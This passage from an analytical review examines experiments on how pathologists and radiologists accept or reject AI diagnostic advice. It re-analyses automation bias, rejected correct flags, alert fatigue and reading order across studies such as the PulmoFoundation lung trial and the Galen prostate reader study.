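Time pressure did not make negative consultations more common. There were 19 in 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 in 280 without it. The average error in these cases was larger with the countdown, at 27.8 points compared with 19.4, and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe. The evidence for this is weak, because with only 19 widely scattered errors in each group, the gap is about 1.35 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

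The evidence is stronger that hurried participants relied more on the AI in general. On the variant measure, average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. In the statistical model, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Part of the increase could still reflect poorer first estimates, since participants who guess quickly have less reason to stick to their guess.

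More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Across four experience groups, from under five years to over 15, reliance fell by 0.06 from each group to the next, or 0.18 in total. But only two participants had under five years of experience. Lower reliance also does not guarantee better judgement, because it can mean ignoring good advice.

Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after each estimate. Those who had been more confident without AI later relied on it slightly less, by 0.03 per point of confidence, though this result was of borderline statistical significance. Those who were more confident with AI relied on it more, by 0.08 per point. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that confidence with AI may increase reliance. Reliance could equally increase confidence, since people may feel surer of an estimate because it is close to the AI's.

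### When the AI repeats the pathologist's mistake

Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) looked for confirmation bias in a companion analysis of the same experiment, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*. They selected estimates that were more than 5 points from the truth both with and without AI. They compared cases where the AI had made a mistake similar to the participant's with cases where its figure was more than 15 points from the participant's first estimate.

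| | AI made a similar mistake | AI differed by more than 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 78 | 139 |
| Weight of the AI's figure | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Weight of own first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.87 | 3.24 |

Participants seemed to give the AI more weight when it made the same mistake they did, and they were more confident in the result. In a hospital, that confidence could harm patients, because a pathologist who feels sure has little reason to order a stain or ask a colleague.

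The evidence for this is weaker than it appears in the table. To count as a similar mistake, the final estimate also had to be wrong in the same direction as the AI's, which made this group more likely to include participants who stayed close to the AI. The comparison group had no such condition. When the AI's figure and the first estimate are nearly the same, it is also hard to separate their effects on the final answer statistically. On the simpler version of the measure, reliance differed only slightly, at 0.55 for similar mistakes and 0.49 for the comparison group.

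Rosbach and colleagues also report that time pressure reduced confirmation bias. They measured how the gap between the final estimate and the AI's figure grew with the gap between the first estimate and the AI's figure. For each extra 10 points in the original gap, the final gap grew by about 6.5 points without the countdown and 5.6 with it. But if *w* is the weight of advice, the definition implies:

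final gap = (1 − *w*) × original gap

A participant who gave every piece of advice the same weight would produce this pattern without any confirmation bias. The smaller number under time pressure may therefore mean only that hurried participants gave the AI more weight, as the other analyses had shown.

### Wrong labels in earlier experiments

Most diagnoses are a choice between categories, so researchers can't measure a distance between answers. Instead, they compare how often pathologists choose correctly when the AI is right and when it is wrong.

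In an early example, *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification* (2020), Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues built an AI to distinguish the two most common cancers that start in the liver. Eleven pathologists, some of them trainees, diagnosed 80 slides with and without it, at least two weeks apart. Their average accuracy was 89.8% without the AI and 91.4% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

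This small change combined two large effects in opposite directions. Correct AI advice multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by about 4.3, while wrong advice cut them to about a quarter. A pathologist with an 80% chance of being right alone has odds of 4 to 1, and a quarter of that is 1 to 1, or a 50% chance. Kiani and colleagues found these effects at every level of experience, whereas in the tumour-cell experiment, experience seemed to offer some protection.

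The AI was wrong in about 16% of cases, so the estimate of harm is based on about 139 pairs of readings. The pathologists also chose which part of each slide to send to the AI, and a poor choice could have led both the pathologist and the AI to the wrong answer.

*Impact of artificial intelligence on pathologists' decisions* (Meyer, Khademi and colleagues, 2022) examined whether information about an AI tool changes how much people rely on it. In an online experiment, 116 pathologists and students graded 12 prostate biopsies. Accuracy was 87% without AI and 92% with it. Telling participants how accurate the algorithm was and how it reached its decisions made no significant difference. Reliance was associated with a general belief that AI is useful, but not with participants' opinions of this particular tool.

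Meyer and colleagues take this to suggest that pathologists will rely on AI "regardless of accuracy or explanations". The experiment supports only the narrower claim that describing a tool's accuracy did not change how people used it. Pathologists might still rely less on an inaccurate tool after seeing its mistakes.

Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, had eight pathologists read 115 slides of larynx biopsies with and without AI. Pathologists have no stain that separates invasive larynx cancer from dysplasia, the abnormal growth that can precede it, so they can't check doubtful AI advice by staining, as they could with a prostate biopsy. Sensitivity for invasive cancer rose from 82.7% to 88.8% with AI, so the pathologists missed the cancer in 35 of 312 readings instead of about 54.

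Of those 35 misses, 19 were on six slides that the AI had also got wrong. All eight pathologists read each slide, so the 19 misses were out of 48 readings. In five of the 19, the same pathologist had recognised the cancer without AI. In the other 14, the pathologists missed the cancer both with and without AI, so the AI can't have led them to change a correct diagnosis.

The six slides were difficult. Some had crushed tissue or cells cut at an awkward angle, and one had cancer beneath a normal surface. The AI's confidence score was low on all six, but less experienced pathologists still accepted its labels of low-grade dysplasia or even normal tissue. One head and neck specialist rejected a low-grade label and chose high-grade dysplasia, which was also wrong but less dangerous.

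### The lung trial and its denominators

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed an AI model called PulmoFoundation and tested it with four senior and four junior pathologists at Nanfang Hospital in Guangzhou, China. Their paper, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, gives enough detail to follow each type of change.

The trial used 658 cases and four tasks. Pathologists had to tell primary lung cancers from tumours that had spread to the lung, benign from malignant tissue during surgery, and adenocarcinoma from squamous cell carcinoma. They also had to identify the organ where a tumour had started. Each pathologist read every case once with the AI's label and once without it, four weeks apart, which gave 5,264 pairs of readings. The AI gave only a label, with no confidence score or heatmap.

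Pathologists' accuracy was 83.2% without AI and 91.7% with it. Junior pathologists gained 12.5 percentage points and senior ones 4.4. Agreement between pathologists also rose, from a kappa of 0.55 to 0.76, but people who see the same label will tend to agree more even if it is wrong. When the AI named the wrong organ of origin, pathologists gave the same wrong answer in 48 of 56 readings.

The AI's label was wrong for 15 cases, or 120 readings. The pathologists' answers were as follows:

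| | Right with AI | Wrong with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 22 | 12 |
| Wrong without AI | 4 | 82 |

Of the 94 wrong diagnoses in the right-hand column, 93 matched the AI's label. Guo and colleagues therefore report that pathologists adopted the wrong label in 77.5% of the 120 readings. "Adopted" is too strong, because in 81 of the 93 the pathologist was also wrong without AI. Also, three of the four tasks had only two possible answers, so any wrong diagnosis in those tasks had to match a wrong label.

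That leaves 12 readings in which a pathologist was right alone and gave the AI's wrong answer with it. They can be described in three ways:

| Readings in the denominator | Number | Share that the 12 represent |
|---|---|---|
| All readings with AI | 5,264 | 0.2% |
| Readings with a wrong label | 120 | 10% |
| Readings with a wrong label where the pathologist was right without AI | 34 | 35% |

The paper reports the 0.2% and the 10%. The 35% is calculated from its counts: pathologists kept 22 correct diagnoses despite the wrong label and abandoned 12. This figure is the best measure of how often wrong advice overturned a correct diagnosis, but it is also the least certain. Even if all 34 readings were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 21% to 52%, and the readings come from at most 15 cases and eight people. Pathologists abandoned four of six correct diagnoses when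 telling the two lung cancers apart, and none of three in the readings during surgery.

A hospital deciding whether to use this AI would be interested in the 0.2%, which was small for several reasons:

120/5,264 × 34/120 × 12/34 = 12/5,264

The AI was wrong in 2.3% of readings. When it was wrong, the pathologists' unaided diagnoses were right only 28% of the time, compared with about 85% when the AI was right. The AI's mistakes were mostly on cases that pathologists also found hard, so there were few correct diagnoses that its wrong advice could overturn.

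Neither condition is certain to hold elsewhere. If a new scanner or a different mix of patients raised the AI's error rate to 10% and nothing else changed, pathologists would lose a correct diagnosis in about 1% of readings. If those errors fell on cases that pathologists get right 85% of the time, the figure would be 3%. It would probably be somewhat lower, because pathologists should find it easier to reject wrong advice on easy cases.

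The 12 readings may also overstate the AI's influence, because the trial compares two separate readings of a case and people sometimes change their minds between readings. Half of the pathologists read the cases with AI first and read them unaided four weeks later. In another 20 pairs of readings, a pathologist was right alone but wrong with AI, although the AI's label was correct.

Among the 120 readings, 12 were right only without AI and four were right only with it. If wrong labels had no effect, these numbers should be about equal. A split at least this uneven would then occur by chance about 8% of the time, even if the readings were independent. The result suggests that wrong labels do harm, but 15 cases are too few to be sure.

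Overall, pathologists were right only with AI in 477 pairs and right only without it in 32. The team that developed the model also ran the trial, at a single hospital, so the balance of benefits and losses could differ with other pathologists or a less accurate tool.

### From experiments to routine practice

In these experiments, pathologists, including experienced ones, sometimes gave a wrong answer with AI after giving the right one alone. These errors could be identified because the correct diagnosis was already known. It is much harder to infer from the experiments how often this happens in a hospital.

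In experiments on wrong AI advice, researchers decide how often participants see it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had made up the suggestions. The first 10 mammograms had correct suggestions, which built up the radiologists' trust, but 12 of the next 40 had wrong ones. With a wrong suggestion, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

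Wrong advice was therefore far more common in that experiment than in the lung trial. People may check more carefully if they see many mistakes and stop checking if they rarely see one, so a lower error rate could make each mistake more likely to be accepted. None of the pathology experiments tested this by varying the error rate.

Participants in the tumour-cell experiment also had less information than they would at work, with no clinical background and no access to other slides. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made participants less careful than usual. Pathologists at work can order stains and ask colleagues, which should help them catch some wrong advice. But they also have a queue of other cases to report, and a ten-second countdown does not reproduce that pressure well.

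In all the tissue experiments described here, the AI's output was available during the assisted reading. Participants had judged the same images without AI, but in a separate session. The results are therefore more relevant to concurrent reading than to a second read.

The experiments are also much better at detecting errors of commission (accepting wrong advice) than errors of omission (missing what the tool fails to flag). PulmoFoundation and the larynx tool labelled every case, and the tumour-cell model gave a percentage for every patch, so pathologists always had an answer to accept or reject. A hospital tool may leave a slide unmarked. To measure how that affects pathologists, researchers would need to include slides with cancers that the tool fails to flag and record whether pathologists search them less thoroughly than they would without AI.

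Tests of software on its own can't fill these gaps. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a 2026 study of prostate software, compared the AI with 11 pathologists, but none of them used it in the study. The paper describes automation bias in pathology as an "incompletely characterised" risk.

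## When pathologists reject correct AI advice

A pathologist who overrules the AI may be protecting a patient from a false alarm or discarding a correct warning. A bare count of overrules mixes the two. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out four possible outcomes when a person and an AI start with different answers to a yes-or-no question:

| First answer | AI's advice | Person keeps the first answer | Person switches |
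|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct overrule | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect overrule | Correct reliance |

Incorrect overrules, in which a pathologist rejects correct AI advice, attract less attention than negative consultations, which are cases of over-reliance. This is partly because the patient gets the same diagnosis as without the AI. The error causes no new harm, but the hospital loses the benefit it bought the tool for.

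### Twelve pathologists and 772 slides

The best evidence on this for second reads comes from Ibex's reader study of Galen Second Read, which the FDA summarised in January 2025. Three pathologists at each of four sites took part, and each of the 772 slides had three readers. In one arm, the pathologists read the slides on screen as usual. In the other, they read the slides, reviewed any that Galen had flagged, and then gave a final answer. At least two weeks separated the arms. Slides counted as positive if they showed ASAP or cancer, as in Ibex's test of the software alone.

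Sensitivity rose from 90.5% to 93.9% with Galen, and specificity fell from 91.1% to 87.9%. Galen only reviews tissue that a pathologist has called benign, so the readings that matter most are the 1,140 in which the pathologist had done so:

| Slide called benign | Readings | Changed to positive with Galen |
|---|---|---|
| Actually positive | 113 | 41 (36.3%) |
| Actually benign | 1,027 | 36 (3.5%) |

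The pathologists therefore corrected 41 misses and spoiled 36 correct readings.

Readings changed only from benign to positive. Adding these changes to the usual-practice readings exactly reproduces all 12 pathologists' results. If the pathologists had reread every slide from scratch after two weeks, a few readings would almost certainly have changed from positive to benign by chance. Ibex seems to have let only benign readings change, which fits the product's intended use, but the summary doesn't explain how Ibex combined the study arms. Some of the 41 corrections could be cancers that a pathologist noticed on the second reading before opening the flag.

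Individual pathologists behaved very differently:

| Pathologist | Misses corrected | Benign readings wrongly changed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 83 |
| 6 | 6 of 17 | 0 of 93 |
| 7 | 10 of 13 | 8 of 89 |
| 12 | 8 of 9 | 11 of 86 |

Pathologist 12 corrected 88.9% of misses, the highest share in the study, but also made the most wrong changes. Pathologist 4 changed nothing. Pathologists 7 and 12 together made 18 of the 41 corrections and 19 of the 36 wrong changes, and much of the variation seems to come from how willing pathologists were to accept flags. Pathologist 6 is the exception, with six corrections and no wrong changes. That could reflect good judgement, easier slides or luck.

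### What the exchange means for patients

The 41 corrections and 36 wrong changes are close in number but differ in their consequences. A pathologist who wrongly changes a benign reading to positive will often order a stain, which may correct the mistake before anyone treats the patient. If it doesn't, the man could face a repeat biopsy for ASAP or even treatment for a cancer he doesn't have. If the pathologist misses a cancer, doctors usually stop looking until the man's next test. Some of the 41 corrected slides, however, may have shown only ASAP or a small, low-grade tumour that doctors would have monitored. The FDA's summary doesn't give their grades, so we can't tell from it how valuable the corrections were.

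The balance also depends on how many of the slides called benign are really positive. In the study it was 9.9%, because Ibex had chosen a set in which about half the slides were positive. If pathologists corrected misses and made wrong changes at the same rates elsewhere, 1,000 slides called benign would produce these results:

| Share actually positive | Misses corrected | Benign readings wrongly changed |
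|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 36 | 32 |
| 5% | 18 | 33 |
| 1% | 4 | 35 |

The two columns are equal at about 9%. The figure in routine work is probably well below that, because a man with one overlooked cancer will usually also have several benign slides.

The rates themselves might also differ in routine practice. Readers who know or sense that a test set contains a lot of disease tend to report more of it. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compared radiologists' readings of the same 758 mammography examinations in two settings. Radiologists had flagged 34% in the original screening programme, while those in the study, reading without AI in a set rich in cancers, flagged 59%. Pathologists who saw a set in which half the slides were positive may likewise have been readier to accept Galen's flags than they would be at work. If so, both the 36.3% and the 3.5% are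 too high for routine practice.

### How many correct flags did they reject?

Seventy-two of the 113 missed positive slides stayed missed. Galen will have failed to flag some of them, so not all 72 were cases of a pathologist rejecting correct advice. The FDA's summary does not include the number that Galen flagged.

Ibex's test of the software alone allows a rough estimate of how often pathologists rejected correct flags. In that test, Galen flagged 81.0% of positive slides, all from cases that a pathologist had first called benign. At that rate, it would have flagged about 92 of the 113 and missed about 21. Pathologists accepted 41 flags, so they would have rejected about 51, or 55% of the correct flags. The confidence interval for Galen's sensitivity gives a range of 48% to 61%, and the true uncertainty is wider because the two studies used different slides.

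By the same method, Galen's specificity of 91.6% means it would have falsely flagged about 86 of the 1,027 benign slides. The pathologists accepted 36 of these flags and rejected about 50, or 58%. They rejected nearly the same share of correct flags, 55%, so they seem to have hardly distinguished correct flags from false ones.

This is probably too harsh. Pathologist 12 wrongly changed 12.8% of benign readings, more than the 8.4% that Galen was expected to flag. If flags prompted all those changes, Galen must have raised more false alarms on that pathologist's slides than in the earlier test. If it had done the same on everyone's slides, it would have raised about 131 false flags, and the pathologists would have rejected 73% of them. That would show some ability to tell correct flags from false ones, but not much.

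Pathologist 4 almost certainly rejected both correct and false flags. At its tested error rates, Galen would have flagged about five of that pathologist's six misses and about seven of the 83 benign slides.

### Why rejecting a flag can be reasonable

Most of Galen's flags are false, about 21 in 22 if 3% of the cases called benign are really positive. Bayes' rule gives the figure for any rate of missed cancer. Suppose the rate is 5%. With Galen's sensitivity of 80.8% and specificity of 46.9% per case (a false-alarm rate of 53.1%):

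P(cancer | flag) = (0.808 × 0.05) / (0.808 × 0.05 + 0.531 × 0.95)

= 0.0404 / 0.5449 ≈ 7.4%

About one flagged case in 13 or 14 contains a cancer. Out of 1,000 cases, Galen flags about 545, of which 40 are cancers and 504 are false alarms. It misses another ten cancers.

A flag therefore raises the probability of cancer only from 5% to 7.4%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 2.1%. A pathologist who stained every flagged case would reprocess more than half of the benign cases and carry out 12 or 13 investigations that found no cancer for each one that did. If a second look at the heatmap shows blurred tissue or a familiar benign gland, rejecting the flag without a stain is sensible and will usually be correct.

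The 5% is an assumption. CAP Today's *FDA clears Ibex Prostate Detect* (2025) gives a 13% rate of missed cancers in the studies behind the clearance. If 13% of the cases a hospital diagnosed as benign contained cancer, about one in five or six flags would be correct, compared with one in 66 if only 1% did.

None of this justifies rejecting a flag without looking again. The calculation gives the probability before the pathologist takes that second look, which takes little time. It is also the only way to find the 40 cancers, which by definition didn't stand out the first time.

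Some AI alerts are more likely to be right. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* describes a study led by Karin Dembrower in Stockholm. When only the AI had flagged a mammogram and the woman was called back for more tests, 22% of the recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 3.4% when only one radiologist had flagged it. These percentages cover only women who were recalled, so they exclude any AI flags that radiologists had dismissed. Still, a radiologist would have been wrong to treat the AI's lone flags as less credible than a colleague's.

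### How false alarms teach people to dismiss true ones

When only one in 13 or 14 flagged cases contains cancer, long runs of false alarms are normal. The probability that 20 flagged cases in a row contain no cancer is 0.926²⁰, or about 21%. A pathologist who has just had such a run may start to dismiss flags at a glance.

The pathologist's own experience can make this worse. Pathologists usually don't order a stain or seek a second opinion after rejecting a flag, so one who wrongly rejects a flag will probably remember it as another false alarm. Suppose pathologists reject 55% of Galen's correct flags, as in the estimate above. They would confirm only about 18 of the 40 cancers it flags, and about one flagged case in 30 would appear to them to contain cancer. The tool would seem less than half as useful as it is, which encourages more rejection.

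A test of the software on its own wouldn't detect the damage. If pathologists went from confirming half of Galen's correct flags to confirming a quarter, half as many patients would benefit, but the software's measured sensitivity would still be 80.8%.

Most of the evidence that people tire of alarms comes from other medical fields. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites a systematic review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. The paper argues that each override contains information, because a clinician has weighed a recommendation against knowledge of the patient, whereas people often take such figures as proof of alert fatigue. A 96% override rate could come from exhausted doctors ignoring good warnings, attentive doctors rejecting bad ones, or both, and the rate alone can't show which.

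*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed radiologists who used software that detects bleeding in the brain. Fewer than one in five thought false alerts were rare enough to be acceptable, and 22 of 65 said the time spent on them outweighed the tool's benefits. They were much more willing to trust the AI when it agreed with them than when it didn't. A second-read tool is only useful when it disagrees with the radiologist, so this attitude leaves it with little to contribute.

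Some people still take an AI tool's alerts seriously when it over-calls. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, an evaluation of chest X-ray software in the English health service, one radiologist accepted the excess alerts as a trade-off for sensitivity. Another had asked colleagues to look at young people's X-rays that the AI had called abnormal, but that the radiologist would otherwise have reported as normal without a second thought. False alarms can therefore also create extra work for colleagues.

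AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study of radiologists. The researchers recommended reducing missed cancers before false alerts, since readers may dismiss false alerts themselves. A manufacturer might do the reverse by raising the alert threshold in response to complaints. The researchers also advised against increasing the number of alerts, because alerts lengthened reading times. Only a more accurate tool could both miss fewer cancers and avoid adding alerts.

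None of these studies followed pathologists over months to see whether they accepted fewer correct flags as false ones accumulated. This effect is plausible in tissue diagnosis, but its size is unknown.

### Counting correct and incorrect overrules separately

Several recent experiments give enough detail to separate overrides of correct advice from overrides of wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75% of trials, and participants overrode it in 30.5% of all trials. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so about two-thirds of the overrides were mistakes. Participants overrode 39% of the wrong advice and only 28% of the correct advice, but mistaken overrides were still more common because the AI gave three times as much correct advice as wrong advice.

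Endoscopists showed a similar imbalance when they judged images of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. According to *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, they disregarded correct AI suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. They reached the right diagnosis despite a wrong suggestion in about 5%. Some changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one even after the AI had agreed with them, and experts did this more often than non-experts.

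*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements. Four of the datasets were medical, covering skin cancer and colonoscopy, and none involved tissue slides. When the AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong, people switched only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the person was right, they kept their answer 80% of the time.

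Berger and colleagues analyse these choices with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell good advice from bad from a general readiness to take advice. If *H* is the share of correct advice that people accept and *F* the share of wrong advice, then:

discrimination: d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

bias: c = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means people accept good and bad advice equally often. A positive c means they lean towards rejecting advice, whether it is good or bad.

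The lung trial by Guo and colleagues allows the same calculation for pathologists. Without AI they were wrong in about 800 readings for which the AI had the correct label. With the label in front of them, they were still wrong in about 325 of those. Putting the results together with the estimates for Galen gives:

| | Correct advice rejected | Wrong advice rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
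| Ten datasets, Berger and colleagues | 66% | 80% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Lung trial, Guo and colleagues | 41% | 65% | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Galen reader study, estimated | 55% | 58% to 73% | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.4 |

Neither the lung pathologists nor the people in the ten datasets were good at telling correct advice from wrong advice. The pathologists rejected correct advice less often, but they also accepted wrong advice more often. Some of the pathologists' apparent rejections and acceptances may be ordinary changes of mind between readings.

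In the lung trial, too, pathologists wrongly rejected the AI's advice far more often than they over-relied on it. About 325 readings stayed wrong despite a correct label, while pathologists seem to have abandoned 12 correct diagnoses because of wrong labels. The AI was right about 98% of the time, so they had many more chances to reject correct advice than to follow wrong advice. They would have made fewer mistakes by accepting every label. Accepting every flag from Galen, however, would mean calling over half the benign cases cancer.

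The consequences of rejecting correct advice also vary within a single study. In the larynx experiment by Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues, pathologists disagreed with the AI in 32% of readings, and in around 30% of those they were correcting its mistakes. When the AI was right and the pathologist was wrong, the pathologist had usually confused normal tissue with low-grade dysplasia, a mistake that rarely affects care. But in 15 readings, the AI correctly identified an invasive cancer that the pathologist called high-grade dysplasia. The AI's confidence was high in 12 of those readings.

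Those 15 were only about 6% of the 264 readings in which the AI had labelled a cancer correctly. The figure is much lower than Galen's 55% because most pathologists recognise most larynx cancers without help, so they had no disagreement with the AI. The pathologists also rejected the AI's three false cancer labels, two of which had high confidence scores. A high score therefore did not guarantee that a label was correct, and no stain could resolve the disagreements.

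Berger and colleagues suggest having a person and an AI answer independently and, if they differ, asking a second person who has seen neither answer to break the tie. In their simulations, these tiebreakers agreed with a correct AI 71% of the time, about twice as often as people who had to abandon their own answer to do so. They were worse at rejecting a wrong AI answer, which they did only 47% of the time. Because correct AI answers were more common than wrong ones, overall accuracy still rose by about 4.5 percentage points compared with giving people the AI's advice. The method required a second opinion in 22% to 49% of cases. A similar share of cases went to adjudication in Articulate Pro, but colleagues there could see both answers.

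### Why experts give AI too little weight

There is little direct evidence of why pathologists overrule particular AI outputs. *A quantitative study of pathologists’ perceptions towards artificial intelligence-assisted diagnostic system* suggests that pathologists are cautious about AI because their diagnosis is the gold standard for many cancers and directly determines treatment. Often nobody later in the process would catch an error. Concern about liability may add to this caution. But a cautious attitude to AI in a survey doesn't show why a pathologist dismissed a particular flag.

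*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports a more informative experiment from radiology. In it, 227 radiologists estimated the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays, with and without an AI's estimates and the patient's clinical history. Five specialists supplied the reference standard. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, but its estimates did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy, while the clinical history did.

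After seeing the AI's estimate, the radiologists moved their own about 18% closer to it. The benefits and harms of this advice cancelled out. It helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, or when the radiologist was unsure. It did harm when the AI was uncertain, or when the radiologist had already been confident, usually correctly, that there was no abnormality.

Agarwal and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of how people combine evidence:

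log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(own odds)

The strength of the evidence is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often the AI gives that result when the disease is present as when it is absent. Someone who combines the evidence correctly has *b* = *d* = 1. The radiologists' *d* was close to 1 and their *b* was lower, so they gave the AI too little weight, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect.

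Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of disease, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's evidence should multiply those odds by 4. The odds would become 1 to 1, or 50%. If *b* is 0.5, the radiologist multiplies the odds by only the square root of 4, which is 2, and arrives at 33%. That is too low, but it is better than 20%. Underweighting alone can waste good advice, but it can't make decisions worse than they would be without the AI.

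The harm arises because radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI as an independent source, although both relied on the same X-ray. If the AI's prediction is partly based on a shadow that the radiologist has already taken into account, its evidence might add only a factor of 1.5. The correct answer is then 27%, and the radiologist who moved to 33% has raised their estimate too much despite underweighting the AI.

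Pathologists could make the same mistake, since they and the software examine the same stained tissue. Galen's published accuracy doesn't have this problem, because Ibex measured it on cases that a pathologist had already called benign. On those cases, the strength of a case flag was 0.808 / 0.531, or about 1.5. A pathologist who relied on the tool's accuracy across all biopsies, including obvious cancers, would expect a flag to be much stronger evidence.

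It is less clear whether experts underuse AI because they underrate it or because they overrate themselves. In the radiology experiment, participants gave the AI too little weight, even though only 16% of them thought it inaccurate. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found a different cause among members of the public who judged whether statements were true. They gave the AI about the right weight but were too sure of their own judgement, so they moved too little towards its answer.

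Pathologists' training is closer to that of radiologists, but nobody seems to have run the equivalent test on pathologists. Their reason for rejecting correct advice matters because seeing how often the AI is right might change the behavior of someone who underrates it, while someone who overrates their own reading needs to learn about the cancers they missed. They won't learn about those cancers if nobody follows up on the flags they rejected.

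## Reading order, display and training as safeguards

Pathologists differ greatly in how readily they accept AI advice, and a hospital has little direct control over that. But it can decide when the AI's output appears, what the screen displays, how many people read a case and how pathologists are trained. Most of these safeguards aim to stop pathologists from accepting wrong advice. Some work by making pathologists more sceptical of all advice, which also leads them to reject more correct advice.

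### Committing to a diagnosis first

A pathologist who records a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output can't anchor on that output while forming the diagnosis. This should reduce negative consultations. But people dislike reopening a decision they have just made, so they may also dismiss correct advice.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (*Who Goes First?*, 2022) tested both effects with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each radiologist looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight gave provisional answers, which they could revise after seeing the output. The reference standard was the majority view of 10 to 13 expert radiologists.

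| | AI from the start | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Wanted a second opinion on a critical finding they saw but the AI had not flagged | 22% | 9% |
| Images on which they found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The accuracy figures cover only findings on which radiologists seldom disagree, where the reference standard is most reliable. Answering before seeing the AI's result raised accuracy by four percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by two when the AI was right. Both differences could be due to chance. If they are real, answering first would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time, and Mars's AI was wrong on about 6% of all findings.

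In the terms of signal detection theory, the order seems to have changed the radiologists' bias but not their discrimination. If every answer that matched the AI counts as an acceptance, d′ was about 2.1 for the group that saw the AI first and 2.0 for the other. (These values partly reflect the radiologists' own skill, so they aren't comparable with the earlier ones for pathologists.)

The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, and revised about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. They were less likely than the other group to treat a conflict as a reason for doubt, and less inclined to ask a colleague about it. They also felt that the AI slowed them down more, although both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image.

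Pathologists in the Galen reader study were more willing than the radiologists to revise their diagnoses, accepting very roughly two-fifths of the flags. They were alerted only when Galen flagged a case they had called benign, while the radiologists had to review 33 findings on every image. A second read may therefore work better if it gives the reader few findings to recheck.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. The guide *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* cites several studies in which concurrent reading was faster than a second read and performance was only slightly worse. *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance* suggests that order matters less for detection than for diagnosis. A reader looking for suspicious spots can add the AI's findings to their own in either order, but a pathologist choosing between two grades can keep only one.

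Patients may prefer doctors to assess a case before seeing the AI's output. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people who read about imaginary consultations were wary of diagnostic AI unless the doctor made an independent assessment first.

### The concurrent phase of Articulate Pro

After the second-read phase, the three English hospitals let pathologists consult Paige Prostate whenever they liked. Browning and colleagues compared 604 cases from this phase with 564 from the period before AI:

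| | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted change in average turnaround, hours | −30.1 | +6.4 | −28.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | −40.7 to −19.5 | −7.8 to 20.6 | −61.1 to 3.4 |
| Cases with IHC, before AI | 38.9% | 25.7% | 40.0% |
| Cases with IHC, with AI | 24.1% | 14.0% | 20.7% |

Only site A had a statistically significant fall in turnaround time. Most of the reduction there, 24.7 hours, came after the laboratory had passed the case to the pathologist. Site B times its reports to suit the multidisciplinary meeting, which may explain why faster reading didn't produce earlier reports. At site C, only two of the four pathologists took part in both periods.

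IHC use fell significantly at all three hospitals, even after adjustment for the mix of diagnoses. Further opinions at site A fell from 8.3% to 5.7% of cases, which could be due to chance. The distribution of diagnoses and Grade Groups did not change significantly at any hospital.

That stability is reassuring about large shifts in diagnosis, but it can't rule out automation bias. The comparison had neither an unaided diagnosis of each case nor an independent reference standard, so it could not detect negative consultations. It compared two different groups of patients, and if wrong advice had led pathologists to report ten cancers as benign and ten benign biopsies as cancer, the totals would have been the same.

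Even errors in one direction could have gone unnoticed. Cancer made up 76.2% of site A's cases before AI and 76.5% with it, but that difference has a margin of error of about ±6.6 percentage points. In the lung trial by Guo and colleagues, 0.2% of readings were negative consultations.

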